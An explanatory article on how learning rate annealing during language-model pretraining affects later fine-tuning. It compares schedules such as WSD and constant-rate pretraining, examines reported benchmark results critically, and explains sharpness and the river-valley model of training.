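# How Learning Rate Annealing in Pretraining Affects Later Fine-Tuning

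## Learning rate schedules and the stages of training

The learning rate controls how much each training step changes a neural network. Learning rate annealing lowers it towards a small value or zero as training ends. Most developers of large language models anneal during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, because the model then predicts text better. Before most people use the model, developers train it further to follow instructions, avoid harmful output or work in a new field. Since 2025, several research groups have asked whether annealing makes this later training less effective.

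### Weights, loss and steps

A language model is a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Given a stretch of text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, so lower is better. Researchers also report perplexity, the exponential of the loss. A loss of 2.0 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, roughly the uncertainty of a choice among seven equally likely tokens.

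At each training step the computer takes a batch of text and works out the gradient, the slope of the loss with respect to every weight. It then moves the weights a little way downhill:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t\, g_t$$

Here $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $g_t$ for the gradient at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ for the learning rate. Most of the models discussed here use AdamW, an optimizer that rescales each weight's gradient using running averages of that weight's past gradients before taking the step. AdamW also shrinks the weights slightly at each step. This is called "weight decay", and it is a separate setting from the decay of the learning rate.

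### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a now-common order of training stages. Pretraining on a very large body of general text comes first. Mid-training continues the same next-token prediction on a smaller, selected dataset, and a further stage adapts the model to long documents. Post-training then begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns from example prompts and answers. Preference training, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, comes next, followed by reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs.

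The learning rate mostly shrinks along this chain, though not smoothly. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) gives the settings for one run through the later stages with the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2. In mid-training, the learning rate started at $7.4 \times 10^{-5}$ and fell linearly to zero, so SFT began with a fully annealed model. The rate rose again to $3 \times 10^{-5}$ in SFT before falling to zero. In preference training it peaked at $2.5 \times 10^{-6}$ and again fell to zero, and in reinforcement learning it stayed constant at $5 \times 10^{-7}$.

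### Four schedules

A schedule is the rule that sets the learning rate $\eta_t$ at each step. All the common schedules start with a warmup, a short increase from near zero to the peak rate that keeps early training stable, but they differ in how the rate changes afterward.

The warmup-stable-decay schedule (WSD) holds the peak for most of the run and lowers the rate only near the end. Yano, Kiyono and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training LLM without Learning Rate Decay Enhances Supervised Fine-Tuning*, write it as

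$$\eta(t)=\begin{cases}\eta_{\max}\,\dfrac{t}{T_{\text{warmup}}} & t\le T_{\text{warmup}}\\[2ex] \eta_{\max} & T_{\text{warmup}}<t\le T_{\text{stable}}\\[1ex] \eta_{\max}\left[(1-\alpha)\,\dfrac{T-t}{T-T_{\text{stable}}}+\alpha\right] & T_{\text{stable}}<t\le T\end{cases}$$

where $T$ is the total number of steps, $T_{\text{stable}}$ the step at which the decay phase begins, and $\alpha$ the final rate as a fraction of the peak. Setting $\alpha = 0$ takes the rate to zero. Setting $\alpha = 1$ removes the decay phase altogether, which gives the warmup-stable-only schedule (WSO).

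The linear and cosine schedules start to fall as soon as warmup ends. The linear schedule follows a straight line:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\max}\left[(1-\alpha)\,\frac{T-t}{T-T_{\text{warmup}}}+\alpha\right]$$

The cosine schedule follows half a wave, slow at both ends and fastest in the middle:

$$\eta(t)=\eta_{\max}\left[\alpha+\frac{1-\alpha}{2}\left(1+\cos\left(\pi\,\frac{t-T_{\text{warmup}}}{T-T_{\text{warmup}}}\right)\right)\right]$$

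This example uses a peak learning rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ and 80,000 steps, with 1,000 steps of warmup. The WSD decay phase covers the last 25% of steps, so $T_{\text{stable}}$ is 60,000. These settings are close to those Yano and colleagues used. The learning rates, in units of $10^{-4}$, are as follows.

| Step | WSO | WSD to zero | WSD to 10% | Linear to zero | Cosine to zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
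| 500 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 30,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 1.90 | 2.11 |
| 60,000 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 0.76 | 0.45 |
| 70,000 | 3.00 | 1.50 | 1.65 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| 78,000 | 3.00 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.08 | 0.005 |
| 80,000 | 3.00 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |

By step 60,000, where WSD has not yet begun to decay, the cosine schedule is down to 15% of the peak.

Cosine was long the default, but it requires developers to choose the length of the run in advance. Dremov, Hägele and colleagues (2025) explain in *Training Dynamics of the Cooldown Stage in Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rate Scheduler* that a run resumed after its cosine curve has ended does worse than one whose curve had the right length from the start. A WSD run can resume from any point in its constant phase without that penalty. *Agaram 2.5B* (2026), a paper on a Tamil language model, gives two more practical advantages of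 WSD. A short decay can finish training from any checkpoint (saved copy of the weights) in the constant phase, and the start of the decay is a natural time to change the data.

### Why developers anneal, and how far

Under WSD, the loss falls slowly during the constant phase and then drops steeply once the learning rate begins to fall. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay* (2026) treats this pattern as typical of the schedule. Dremov and colleagues tried several decay shapes on a 210-million-parameter model and found that perplexity on held-out text fell along a curve much like the learning rate's.

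Production runs are poorly suited to measuring how much annealing lowers the loss. In the Agaram run, the learning rate began to fall at the same time as the data mix changed and the context grew longer, so their effects on the loss cannot be separated. Yano and colleagues trained models on the same data and changed only the learning rate schedule. At 8 billion parameters, the final validation loss was 2.119 with a constant rate, 2.005 with WSD to zero and 1.992 with linear decay to zero. Compared with the constant rate, WSD reduced the loss by about 5% and perplexity from 8.3 to 7.4. At 1 billion parameters, WSD reduced the loss by about 3%, from 2.431 to 2.360.

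von Rütte, Fluri and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behavior of Discrete Diffusion Language Models*, measured a steadier gain of 2.45%, give or take 0.14, from annealing over the last fifth of training, and it held in extrapolations to their 10-billion-parameter run. Their models learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token, so the constant may not carry over to ordinary language models.

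Models with lower loss usually score higher on benchmarks, but not always. In *From Data to Device*, Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter German model with and without a final annealing phase of 20 billion tokens, and the annealed versions scored higher on German tasks. In the 8-billion-parameter comparison by Yano and colleagues, the model trained with WSD to zero averaged 67.1 on seven benchmarks, and the constant-rate model averaged 66.3. The linear and cosine models averaged only 65.3 and 64.8, although both had much lower loss than the constant-rate model.

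Yano and colleagues put common practice at a final rate between zero and 10% of the peak, and the recipes of 2026 fit that range:

- *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a linear fall to zero over roughly the last 15% of training.
- *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) gives a decay phase of 5 trillion tokens out of 20 trillion, ending at 1% of the peak.
- *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) has pretraining stop at 10%, with mid-training still to come.

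Some developers keep the learning rate above zero at the end of a stage because they know that more training will follow. According to *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), the learning rate for the two smaller Trinity models fell to zero and had to be raised again, or re-warmed, for long-context training. The rate for the largest model stopped at a tenth of its peak, so the next stage could continue the decay to a twentieth. In *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026), the rate stays constant through most of mid-training and falls to zero only in its last stage. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that, after trying several peak rates for mid-training, the developers chose 5% of the pretraining maximum to balance forgetting and learning.

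### Sharpness, forgetting and plasticity

By the end of pretraining the weights sit near the bottom of a hollow in the loss. The gradient is small there, and what distinguishes one model from another is how fast the loss climbs as the weights move away. The Hessian $H$ records this. It is the square matrix of second derivatives, $H_{ij} = \partial^2 L / \partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j$, with one row and one column for every weight, and the curvature along any direction $u$ is

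$$\kappa(u; H) = \frac{u^\top H u}{\lVert u \rVert^2}$$

Sharpness summarizes the Hessian as a single number for how steeply the loss curves upward, and researchers measure it in different ways. The largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(H)$, is the curvature in the steepest direction. The trace, $\mathrm{Tr}(H) = \sum_i \partial^2 L/\partial\theta_i^2$, which Yano and colleagues use, adds up the curvature over all directions. A cruder test, which doesn't require computing the Hessian, is to add random noise to the weights and record the rise in loss. When the noise is small and equally strong in every direction, the average rise is proportional to the trace.

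Which of two minima is sharper can depend on the measure used. In a model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, the loss $\tfrac12(100a^2 + b^2)$ has a Hessian with largest eigenvalue 100 and trace 101. For the loss $\tfrac12(60a^2 + 60b^2)$, these values are 60 and 120. The first minimum is therefore sharper by the largest eigenvalue but flatter by the trace. Sharpness can also vary with direction. At the first minimum, moving $a$ by 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5, while moving $b$ by the same amount raises it by 0.005.

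Forgetting is the loss of pretrained abilities through later training. Watts, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, measure it in most of their experiments by running the fine-tuned model on pretraining text again:

$$\text{forgetting} = L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{FT}}) - L_{\text{PT}}(\theta_{\text{PT}})$$

Here $L_{\text{PT}}$ is the loss on pretraining text, and $\theta_{\text{PT}}$ and $\theta_{\text{FT}}$ are the weights before and after fine-tuning. A single fine-tuning run gives little information about a base model, because with a lower learning rate the model would have forgotten less and learned less. Watts and colleagues therefore fine-tune each base model many times, at learning rates from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-2}$, and plot each result by its loss on the new task and on pretraining text. They then discard every result that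 another run of the same model beats on both losses. The remaining results form the learning–forgetting frontier, which shows the best combinations of the two losses that the base model can reach.

Plasticity is the ability to learn a new task well through further training. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) measure it by fine-tuning a model on a task and scoring it on that task. They found that pretraining loss predicts plasticity poorly. In a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 140 tokens per parameter, a weight decay of 0.1 gave the lowest pretraining loss, but 0.3 gave the best scores after fine-tuning on reasoning tasks. Watts and colleagues found a similar mismatch for annealing at 60 million parameters. A decay phase of 20% of training was best for the base model, but the shortest they tried, 5%, gave the best frontier.

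### Three questions about an annealed model

"Does annealing hurt fine-tuning?" can mean at least three things, and an experiment may settle one of them while leaving the others open.

An annealed model might be rigid, meaning that it learns less than an unannealed one when both are fine-tuned with the same data, learning rate and number of steps. Comparing their losses on the new task would test this.

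The annealed model might instead be brittle, meaning that it loses more of what it knew when its weights change by a given amount. To test this, researchers have to change both models' weights by the same amount, for instance by adding the same quantity of noise, and then compare how much worse each model performs on pretraining text. Fine-tuning both models with the same recipe does not guarantee an equal change, because the same learning rate can change their weights by different amounts. A model whose weights barely change will look rigid, and it may also appear to forget very little even if it is brittle.

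Developers care most about whether the annealed model still ends up worse when each model is fine-tuned with its own best settings. Suppose it loses twice as much of its earlier ability as an otherwise identical unannealed model when their weights move equally far, but its weights need to move much less to reach the same loss on the new task. The annealed model is certainly brittle, but the two may end up performing equally well.

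In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) show that the effect of pretraining length on fine-tuning depends on the fine-tuning learning rate and on what is measured. They varied the length of pretraining and, in their controlled experiments, annealed every model's learning rate to zero. The damage from a fixed amount of noise added to the weights grew steadily with the number of pretraining tokens, as did the damage from fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate. When they tuned the rate for each model, the outcome depended on how quickly the best rate fell as pretraining got longer. If it fell fast enough, the smaller updates made up for the extra fragility, and both the new task and the old abilities kept improving. If it fell slowly, only the old abilities suffered, and if it stayed constant, both did. In their 30-million-parameter models,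 with tuned rates, very long pretraining eventually worsened the pretraining perplexity after fine-tuning on mathematics and code but did not harm the new task. On one question-classification dataset, it harmed the new task but not the pretraining perplexity.

The best SFT learning rate also changes with annealing. Yano and colleagues tried rates from $5 \times 10^{-7}$ to $10^{-3}$ on every model. At 1 billion parameters, the best rate was $3 \times 10^{-4}$ for the constant-rate model and $10^{-4}$ for all six annealed models. Fine-tuning all seven at the higher rate would probably have exaggerated the constant-rate model's advantage, but it still performed best after SFT when each model used its own best rate.

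## Fine-tuning results with and without a decay phase

Yano and colleagues ran the most direct test so far of whether leaving out the decay phase improves a model after fine-tuning. They pretrained 1B- and 8B-parameter models under seven schedules: WSO, plus WSD, linear and cosine schedules that each decayed to either 10% of the peak learning rate or zero. They trained the 1B models on 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu, a filtered web dataset, and report using 500 billion for the 8B models. The batch size and step count listed for the 8B models multiply to about a trillion tokens, so one of these three figures is probably wrong, but the error would apply equally to all seven schedules.

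Yano and colleagues then ran one pass of SFT on each model at several learning rates, using the Tülu 3 mixture, a public set of prompts and answers. For each model, they kept the run with the best AlpacaEval score. The SFT scores below average that run's results on AlpacaEval, TruthfulQA and MMLU. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge, here Llama-3-70B-Instruct, prefers a model's answer to a reference answer. TruthfulQA asks questions that many people get wrong, and MMLU has multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects. The last column comes from a second set of 1B models, trained on 2 trillion tokens, about 100 times the usual compute-optimal amount for that size.

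| Schedule | 1B: pretraining loss | 1B: SFT average | 8B: pretraining loss | 8B: SFT average | 1B, 2T tokens: SFT average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WSO | 2.431 | 54.4 | 2.119 | 55.0 | 50.4 |
| WSD to 10% | 2.364 | 54.1 | 2.011 | 53.1 | 49.7 |
| WSD to zero | 2.360 | 53.1 | 2.005 | 53.6 | 49.4 |
| Linear to 10% | 2.380 | 53.4 | 2.004 | 53.3 | 49.2 |
| Linear to zero | 2.376 | 53.2 | 1.992 | 53.9 | 49.1 |
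| Cosine to 10% | 2.379 | 53.4 | 2.001 | 53.6 | 49.3 |
| Cosine to zero | 2.376 | 53.4 | 2.000 | 53.8 | 49.4 |

WSO, which has no decay phase, had the worst pretraining loss but the highest average score after SFT. At 8B, its loss was 0.127 higher than the best annealed model's, but after SFT its average was 1.1 points above the highest-scoring annealed model. At 1B, its loss was 0.071 higher and its lead after SFT was 0.3 points. In the 2-trillion-token runs, the loss gap was 0.048 and the lead was 0.7 points.

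### How solid the lead is

These differences are small, and Yano and colleagues report no repeat runs with other random seeds. The best available guide to the noise is the spread among the six annealed models. At 1B their scores span 1.0 point, three times WSO's lead, so that result would mean little by itself. They span 0.8 points at 8B and 0.6 in the 2-trillion-token runs, both slightly less than WSO's lead. The three comparisons are more convincing together, because if the schedule had no effect, WSO would rank first of the seven models in all three by chance about once in 343 attempts.

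There is no sign of a graded effect, though. If more annealing did more harm, stopping at 10% of the peak should be better than going to zero. At 8B it was worse under all three schedules. At 1B it was a full point better under WSD and made almost no difference under cosine. Ten percent and zero are close together compared with a constant rate, so noise could mask a real effect, but the evidence that annealing does harm comes from comparing WSO with everything else.

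Most of WSO's lead comes from TruthfulQA, where it ranked first in all three comparisons. At 1B, it scored 1.5 points higher than the closest alternative, WSD to 10%, on TruthfulQA and 0.1 higher on AlpacaEval, but 0.7 lower on MMLU. At 8B, it scored 1.9 points higher than linear to zero on TruthfulQA and 1.3 higher on AlpacaEval, but 0.1 lower on MMLU. It ranked fourth of seven on MMLU at both sizes, and at 8B it scored 42.7 against 43.7 for WSD to zero. It led on MMLU only in the 2-trillion-token runs, by 0.3 points. "Better after SFT" therefore means a fairly consistent gain on TruthfulQA, a smaller gain in instruction following, and no dependable gain in general knowledge.

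The use of AlpacaEval raises two concerns. First, it served both to choose each model's learning rate and as a third of the final score, and picking the best of several runs by a test score inflates that score. However, all seven models had this advantage, and WSO still ranks first in all three comparisons, by between 0.4 and 0.8 points, when AlpacaEval is dropped from the average. Second, the reference answers come from a WSO model of the same size, fine-tuned at the lowest rate in the sweep, $5 \times 10^{-7}$. This reference model was barely tuned, which explains why the evaluated models win about 75% to 84% of the time. Every schedule was compared against the same answers, so WSO gets no automatic advantage, and it is hard to say which schedules a subtler bias would favor. Reference answers from an unrelated model would have been safer.

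Choosing the learning rate by AlpacaEval may matter more for the other two benchmarks. *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, a 2026 study of fine-tuning settings, found that learning rates with nearly indistinguishable scores on the new task differed sharply in how much earlier ability they destroyed. Some caused a drop of more than 12 percentage points, which the study calls catastrophic. Choosing a rate by instruction following alone will sometimes lead to such a drop. Rofin, Varre and Flammarion (2026), in *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining*, found a related pattern when they fine-tuned four 1-billion-parameter models from different developers on human–assistant dialogues, each at several rates. At equal training loss, the runs with higher rates scored lower on six tests of general ability.

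As at 1B, the fine-tuning learning rate selected for WSO at 8B was $3 \times 10^{-4}$, while five of the six annealed models got $10^{-4}$ or less. WSO's middling MMLU scores may therefore partly reflect its higher learning rate. It is also possible that WSO could tolerate the higher rate because it is less easily damaged. Yano and colleagues would expect this, since they measured two to three times as much sharpness in the annealed models, using the Hessian trace. Scores for every rate in the sweep would help separate these possibilities, but Yano and colleagues published benchmark results only for the selected runs.

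The paper lists eight learning rates and describes the sweep as identical for every model. However, the selected rate for 16 of its 45 fine-tuned models, including WSO at both sizes, is either $3 \times 10^{-4}$ or $3 \times 10^{-5}$, and neither is on the list. The list is most likely incomplete. If instead some models received extra runs at rates between the listed ones, those models had more chances at a high AlpacaEval score.

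With all seven schedules, models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens scored lower on TruthfulQA and MMLU after SFT than models pretrained on 350 billion, although their benchmark scores before SFT were mostly higher. WSO, which has no decay phase, fell from 43.4 to 38.7 on TruthfulQA and from 35.9 to 34.5 on MMLU. This looks like the catastrophic overtraining that Springer and colleagues described, although batch sizes and selected SFT rates also differed between the two sets of runs. Even so, WSO stayed ahead of the other schedules.

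### Annealing during mid-training

Yano and colleagues also tested a three-stage pipeline. They pretrained on the OLMo 2 data mix, continued with that model's mid-training mix, and then applied the same SFT. Mid-training covered 150 billion tokens for the 1B models, 225 billion for the 8B models, and 500 billion for a separate set of 1B models pretrained on 2 trillion tokens. Within each of these three sets, all models were trained on the same data and differed only in their pretraining and mid-training schedules. During mid-training, the learning rate either stayed at its final pretraining value or fell linearly to zero.

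The SFT average here covers seven benchmarks: the earlier three plus GSM8K (school mathematics problems), DROP (reading comprehension), AGI Eval (questions from human exams) and BigBench-Hard (difficult reasoning tasks).

| Pretraining | Mid-training | 1B | 8B | 1B, 2T tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | 36.2 | 44.7 | 34.2 |
| Constant | To zero | 35.4 | 42.2 | 32.3 |
| WSD to 10% | Constant | 35.0 | 43.7 | 31.8 |
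| WSD to 10% | To zero | 34.2 | 42.5 | 31.5 |
| Linear to 10% | Constant | 32.9 | 41.4 | 32.8 |
| Linear to 10% | To zero | 31.6 | 39.9 | 32.2 |
| Cosine to 10% | Constant | 32.5 | 40.2 | 32.1 |
| Cosine to 10% | To zero | 31.8 | 39.6 | 31.5 |

A constant rate throughout gave the best result in every column. But much of the difference between models with different pretraining schedules may have nothing to do with how they respond to fine-tuning. A model that finished pretraining at 10% of the peak also began mid-training at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, a tenth of the rate used for the constant-rate models, and so had less opportunity to learn from the new data. At 8B, the model with constant-rate pretraining and annealed mid-training already averaged 64.5 on five benchmarks before SFT, while none of the six models with annealed pretraining exceeded 59.5.

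Comparing models that share a pretraining schedule and differ only in mid-training is safer. In all twelve such pairs, the model with a constant learning rate in mid-training performs better after SFT. In nine of these pairs, the learning rate had already been annealed during pretraining. The constant-rate models in those nine also had better benchmark scores before SFT, so they kept an advantage they already had.

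The remaining three pairs began with constant-rate pretraining and are the cleanest comparisons in the paper. Annealing in mid-training lowered the validation loss by 0.062 at 1B, 0.102 at 8B and 0.055 in the 2-trillion-token set. After SFT, however, the annealed models scored 0.8, 2.5 and 1.9 points lower than their counterparts.

Much of the constant-rate models' advantage after SFT comes from mathematics. At 8B, the constant-rate model scored 54.7 on GSM8K and the annealed model scored 34.5. On the other six benchmarks, the annealed 8B model averaged slightly higher, 43.5 to 43.0, while the constant-rate models in the other two pairs still led by about 0.6 points.

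The 20-point gap at 8B is odd. Before SFT the two models scored 52.8 and 53.9 on GSM8K, and both received SFT at the very low learning rate of $10^{-6}$. It would be surprising if training at that rate removed over a third of one model's arithmetic ability and none of the other's. The prompt also changed, from eight worked examples before SFT to one afterward, so the annealed model may have performed worse because of the new format. SFT may also really have damaged its arithmetic that much. A second SFT run with the original prompt would largely settle the question.

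In the 2-trillion-token pair, the GSM8K gap was about as large before SFT (23.1 against 13.7) as after it (30.3 against 20.4), so fine-tuning did not create it. However, on four of five benchmarks, the annealed model's scores before SFT are identical to those of the model pretrained with WSD to 10%, despite a clear difference in loss. This suggests a copying error in the paper, so these figures need some care.

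The selected SFT rates also varied widely in the 8B set, from $10^{-6}$ for the two models with constant-rate pretraining to $10^{-4}$ for one pretrained with WSD. After its light fine-tuning, the WSO model scored 42.9 on MMLU and 64.1 on AlpacaEval. The WSD model scored higher on both, at 49.5 and 69.7, but had a lower average because of GSM8K, DROP and AGI Eval. A developer who wanted a chat assistant might well prefer the WSD model.

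### Shorter decay phases and higher peak rates

Watts and colleagues worked with much smaller models and searched the fine-tuning settings far more thoroughly. They trained their 60-million-parameter model on 192 billion tokens, or 3,200 per parameter, with decay phases of different lengths. They then fine-tuned each version on 10 million tokens of StarCoder, a collection of program code, at 43 learning rates. The frontier improved consistently as the decay phase got shorter, and a 5% decay phase gave the best frontier, while 20% gave the lowest pretraining loss. They report similar trends on their other fine-tuning datasets, which cover mathematics, instruction following and music.

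Five percent of this run is still 9.6 billion tokens, and the learning rate fell to a tenth of its peak in every version. Watts and colleagues did not try a run without decay, so the experiment supports a shorter decay phase but does not directly test WSO.

It would be tempting to extend the trend to zero, but the frontier need not keep improving. The vertical axis is the pretraining loss after fine-tuning, so it includes whatever advantage the base model had to begin with. Write $L_a$ and $L_c$ for the pretraining losses of an annealed and a constant-rate model before fine-tuning, and $F_a$ and $F_c$ for how much each loss rises when both are fine-tuned to the same loss on the new task. The constant-rate model ends up with the lower pretraining loss only if

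$$F_a - F_c > L_c - L_a$$

In the 1B models of Yano and colleagues, the right-hand side was 0.071 for WSD to zero, so a constant-rate model would have to forget at least 0.071 less than its annealed counterpart to match it. Under very gentle fine-tuning neither model forgets much, so the annealed one should perform better. Under heavy fine-tuning the constant-rate model has more room to make up the difference. The two frontiers could easily cross, and the better choice would then depend on how much the developer means to change the model.

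The peak learning rate had a similar effect. Watts and colleagues tried five peaks from $10^{-4}$ to $3 \times 10^{-3}$, under both cosine and WSD. A peak of $3 \times 10^{-4}$ gave the lowest base-model loss under cosine, but the frontier kept improving up to the highest peak, which was ten times as large. Their WSD schedule always decays to 10% of the peak, so a higher peak also means a higher final rate. The run with the highest peak ended at $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which was the best base model's peak rate. The sweep therefore can't separate the benefit of large steps early in training from that of larger steps at the end.

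In a small experiment, *Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) removes a different complication, the unequal losses of the base models. It pretrains 6-million-parameter models at different learning rates until each reaches the same loss on English text, then fine-tunes them until each reaches the same loss on Spanish. The models pretrained at higher rates forgot less English. Since both losses were matched, this is good evidence that the pretraining rate itself changes how much a model forgets, at least in models this small.

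Yano and colleagues gave every schedule the same peak rate of $3 \times 10^{-4}$, which also complicates the comparison between WSO and the annealed schedules. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) compares losses before and after annealing in models of 130 million and 600 million parameters. The best learning rate for an annealed model was up to four times higher than for one still at a constant rate, and the constant-rate models did best at the lowest rate tested. With a lower constant rate, WSO would probably have had a smaller disadvantage in pretraining loss, but judging by the sweep of Watts and colleagues, it might also have lost some of its advantage in fine-tuning. Nobody has yet compared the two kinds of schedule with the peak tuned separately for each.

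In the OpenEuroLLM experiments, annealing tended to lower the loss more as training went on. In the 1B models of Yano and colleagues, its benefit instead shrank from 0.071 at 350 billion tokens to 0.048 at 2 trillion. Batch size may help explain the difference, because the longer run used batches four times as large, and larger batches generally went with a smaller benefit in the OpenEuroLLM experiments.

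### Benchmark scores and retained pretraining loss

Watts and colleagues, working at a smaller scale than Yano and colleagues, also found that the model with the lowest pretraining loss was not the best one to fine-tune. But the two groups measured different things, and a model could do well on one measure and badly on the other, so the smaller study does not necessarily confirm the larger one.

Yano and colleagues measured how well a model performs after SFT at the learning rate that makes it best at following instructions. Their average includes both AlpacaEval, which mainly reflects what the model learned in SFT, and MMLU, which depends largely on what it kept from pretraining. A model could therefore come first by learning more, forgetting less, or both. They did not measure pretraining loss after SFT, which would have helped to tell these apart.

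Watts and colleagues compare models by their pretraining loss once they have learned the new task to a given standard. To get a single number for each model, they find the lowest loss each one can reach on the new task and use the highest of these values as the common target, so that every model can meet it. Each model's score is the lowest pretraining loss among its runs that meet the target. For example, if three models can reach losses of 1.20, 1.25 and 1.30 on code, the target is 1.30, and the first model gets no credit for reaching 1.20. The full frontier of pretraining loss against new-task loss does show that extra learning, but neither the frontier nor the single score measures whether the fine-tuned model gives better answers.

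MMLU is the closest point of comparison because, of the scores in the Yano experiments, it depends most on retained knowledge. If the main benefit of skipping the decay phase were less forgetting, WSO should score well on it. WSO came fourth of seven at both sizes in the standard runs, first in the 2-trillion-token runs, and near the bottom in the 8B mid-training set. These results support the forgetting explanation weakly at best, even allowing for the different SFT learning rates.

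Other differences between the experiments could also affect the size of the result. The 60-million-parameter models had seen about ten times as many tokens per parameter as the standard 1B models, and Springer and colleagues found that damage from fine-tuning grows with the length of pretraining. The fine-tuning data may matter too. Watts and colleagues found that sharpness-aware training, which steers the optimizer toward flatter minima, helped most on code and music and least on Tülu 3, which they suggest is closer to the pretraining text. Yano and colleagues fine-tuned only on Tülu 3 data, so their small gains might be larger on a task less similar to the pretraining text.

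### Related evidence from other groups

Rofin and colleagues, working independently at EPFL, also blame the decay phase. They argue that lowering the learning rate makes the pretrained model sharper, which leads to more forgetting during SFT and would account for catastrophic overtraining. This agrees in direction with the other two groups' results, reached with models from several developers. Their work is more an argument about the mechanism than a second benchmark test of WSO.

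*Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (Li, Gai and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to be careful about extrapolating from 60 million parameters. The group overlaps with that of Watts and colleagues and used the same frontier method to compare AdamW with Muon, a newer optimizer. Across nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs, Muon gave the better frontier when pretraining was short and AdamW when it was long. With fine-tuning on mathematics questions, the changeover came at 320 tokens per parameter for 30-million-parameter models and at only 10 for 600-million-parameter models. The ranking of two pretraining recipes can therefore flip with model size and training length. The ranking of decay lengths might also flip, but we can't tell from these runs because all of them used a WSD schedule with a decay phase.

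Other work is relevant but doesn't settle the question. *Experiment 950*, from the open model-development project Marin, compared linear and cosine schedules before SFT in 1.4-billion-parameter models but included no constant-rate run. *WSM* (Tian, 2026) replaced the decay phase with checkpoint averaging and reports gains over WSD that persist after SFT. *Mix, Don't Tune* (2026) cites Yano and colleagues in support of a constant rate, but the main reason it gives is the convenience of being able to compare checkpoints from different points in a single run.

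Developers of large models have mostly kept the decay phase. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* found that performance kept improving with longer decays in a trial run of about 2 trillion tokens, the opposite of what Watts and colleagues found for fine-tuning. The LLM-jp team chose to decay the learning rate to zero over 100,000 steps, and ran each decay on a separate branch while the main run continued at a constant rate. A developer who works this way already has the constant-rate checkpoint, and could fine-tune both versions with little more than the extra compute for a second SFT run.

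## What annealing does to the shape of the loss

Yano et al., Watts et al. and Rofin et al. all explain their fine-tuning results by arguing that annealing makes a model sharper. Two accounts of training, the river valley and the edge of stability, describe how the learning rate could have this effect. Both start from the case of a single curved direction, which can be worked out by hand.

### The river valley

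*Understanding Warmup-Stable-Decay Learning Rates* (Wen, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposed the river valley model to explain why the loss falls so steeply once the learning rate in a WSD run begins to decay. In this picture, the loss is a long valley with steep walls and a river that slopes gently along its floor. Training makes lasting progress by moving the weights down the river. Each batch of text gives a slightly different gradient, and this noise knocks the weights up the walls, which adds to the loss. A high learning rate moves the weights down the river quickly but also bounces them higher up the walls. When the learning rate falls, the weights settle toward the river and the loss drops.

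The simplest valley has two weights and the loss $L(x,y)=\gamma x^2/2 - y$. Here $x$ is the distance from the river, $y$ the distance traveled along it, and $\gamma$ the curvature of the walls. Training at a constant rate $\eta$ then follows

$$x_{t+1} = (1-\eta\gamma)\,x_t - \eta\,\varepsilon_t, \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta$$

where $\varepsilon_t$ is gradient noise with mean zero and variance $s^2$. After $k$ steps the model has moved $\eta k$ down the river. Across the valley, the pull of the walls eventually balances the noise. The variance $V$ of $x$ then stays the same from one step to the next:

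$$V = (1-\eta\gamma)^2 V + \eta^2 s^2 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad V = \frac{\eta s^2}{\gamma(2-\eta\gamma)}$$

The average height above the river is

$$\frac{\gamma V}{2} = \frac{\eta s^2}{2(2-\eta\gamma)} \approx \frac{\eta s^2}{4} \quad\text{when } \eta\gamma \text{ is small.}$$

The curvature cancels out of the excess loss, because steeper walls keep the model closer to the river but raise the loss more per unit of distance. The excess loss is proportional to the learning rate, so a tenfold cut removes about nine tenths of it. For a valley with many walls, the theorem of Wen and colleagues gives $\eta s^2/2$ per direction, twice the value that follows from their analysis of the quadratic. The discrepancy doesn't affect the argument, which depends only on the proportionality.

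Under the same equations, the learning rate has to decay gradually. Without noise, the distance from the river is multiplied by $1-\eta\gamma$ at each step, so settling takes roughly $1/(\eta\gamma)$ steps. Cutting the rate to zero immediately would leave the model partway up a wall, while a gradual decay lets it keep descending as the noise shrinks. For this quadratic, Wen and colleagues show that the loss falls fastest when the learning rate shrinks roughly as one over the number of decay steps.

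To look for such a valley in a real model, they trained a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 and measured the loss along straight lines between checkpoints. Between two checkpoints from the constant phase, at 20 and 25 billion tokens, the loss dipped and then rose, as it would between two points on opposite walls. They also annealed for 5 billion tokens starting from the 20-billion-token checkpoint, and the loss fell smoothly along the line from that checkpoint to the annealed one. *Universal Dynamics of Warmup Stable Decay*, by Belloni, Noci and Orvieto, also reports both patterns in a 160-million-parameter language model and a small image classifier.

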